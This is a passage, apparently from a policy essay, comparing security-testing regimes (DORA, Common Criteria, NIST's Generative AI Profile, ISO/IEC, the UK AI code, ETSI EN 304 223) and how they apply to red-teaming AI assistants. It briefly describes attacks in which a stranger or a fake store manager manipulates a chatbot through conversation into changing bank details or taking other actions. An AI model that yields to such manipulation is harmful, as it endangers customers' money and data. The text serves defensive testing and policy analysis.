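The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires most financial firms, except very small ones, to have a testing program. They must test the technology behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The law lists suitable methods, including vulnerability scans, performance tests, source code reviews and penetration tests.

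Authorities select some firms for a much harder exercise, called threat-led penetration testing. They consider how much a firm's failure would affect the financial system and how exposed its technology is. A selected firm normally undergoes the exercise at least every three years. Specialists study who is likely to attack the firm and how, then attack its live systems. Under the detailed rules, this active phase lasts at least twelve weeks. Most staff don't know about the exercise, so it also tests whether they notice the attack.

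DORA requires the expensive exercise only of firms where a failure could do the most damage. Ordinary firms still use some attack-based methods, and the selected firms still have to do their yearly basic tests. This is more defensible than limiting all red-teaming to high-stakes systems. The two levels of testing resemble the shop's choice between an afternoon of attacks by its clerks and a $50,000 exercise by specialists.

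The law covers an AI system that supports a bank's critical functions in the same way as other software, though it was not written for AI. More importantly, the authorities choose which firms must undergo the advanced exercise, while the danger in AI may come from one careless connection. A small lender whose chatbot can change customers' bank details might never face that exercise, even if a stranger could empty an account by talking to the chatbot.

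The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, has five levels of vulnerability analysis. At the first, evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses and try to exploit them. At the second, they also analyze the product's design themselves. The third, fourth and fifth levels assume increasingly capable attackers, so evaluators analyze the product more thoroughly and attempt harder attacks.

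Evaluators rate an attack by how much time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. The false store manager needs a few minutes and a chat window, so his attack would rank near the bottom. A shop that claimed to resist even the weakest class of attacker would have to stop him. Certificates also make their limits clearer than most reports on AI red-teaming do, because a buyer can see that certification against basic attacks doesn't cover attacks by a well-funded spy agency.

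The scheme treats functional testing and vulnerability analysis as separate kinds of evidence, and all seven of its standard assurance packages include both. A firewall that resists attacks therefore can't earn a certificate if it blocks ordinary traffic it should let through. Higher packages require more of both kinds of evidence.

Copying the scale for AI would be harder. Its ratings depend on expertise and time being scarce, but a program that writes attacks overnight can give a beginner some of both. An attack that once took a specialist several weeks may become possible for anyone, and the assistant's rating would have to drop even if the assistant hadn't changed. A certificate for a language model would need an expiry date, and probably a new evaluation whenever the supplier updated the model.

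### Voluntary standards

Most companies will first encounter red-teaming in a voluntary standard. NIST's *Generative AI Profile*, published in July 2024, is a companion to its general framework for managing AI risks. It recommends red-teaming for several purposes, such as checking resistance to prompt injection, and describes teams made up of experts, members of the public or both. It doesn't require any of this or limit it to a particular class of system. In Texas, a company may have a legal defense if it substantially follows the profile and finds a violation through its own internal review.

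ISO and IEC published their overview of AI testing in 2025, but their specification on red-teaming was still a draft two years after NIST's profile came into use. A company that hires a red team today therefore has no finished ISO/IEC standard to judge the exercise against. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI within an organization, can show that a company has a process for dealing with AI risks, but not that anyone has red-teamed its product.

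The UK technology department (DSIT)'s voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* covers AI systems generally, except those that academics build only for research. Developers are expected to test the security of every model and system they release, and organizations that deploy them are expected to test them again before use. The Code recommends independent testers with relevant skills.

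The European standards body ETSI turned this code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is in force but voluntary. It is separate from the standards still being prepared to support the AI Act's high-risk rules, and meeting it doesn't by itself create a legal presumption that a high-risk system complies with the Act.

The shop would count as an operator under these documents. It would have to test its assistant with the payment code and order records connected, whatever its supplier had already done to the model and however low the stakes. No authority will fine the shop for ignoring a voluntary standard, but a payment company or an insurer could require compliance in its contract with the shop. The test would then be compulsory, even though the AI Act barely regulates the assistant.
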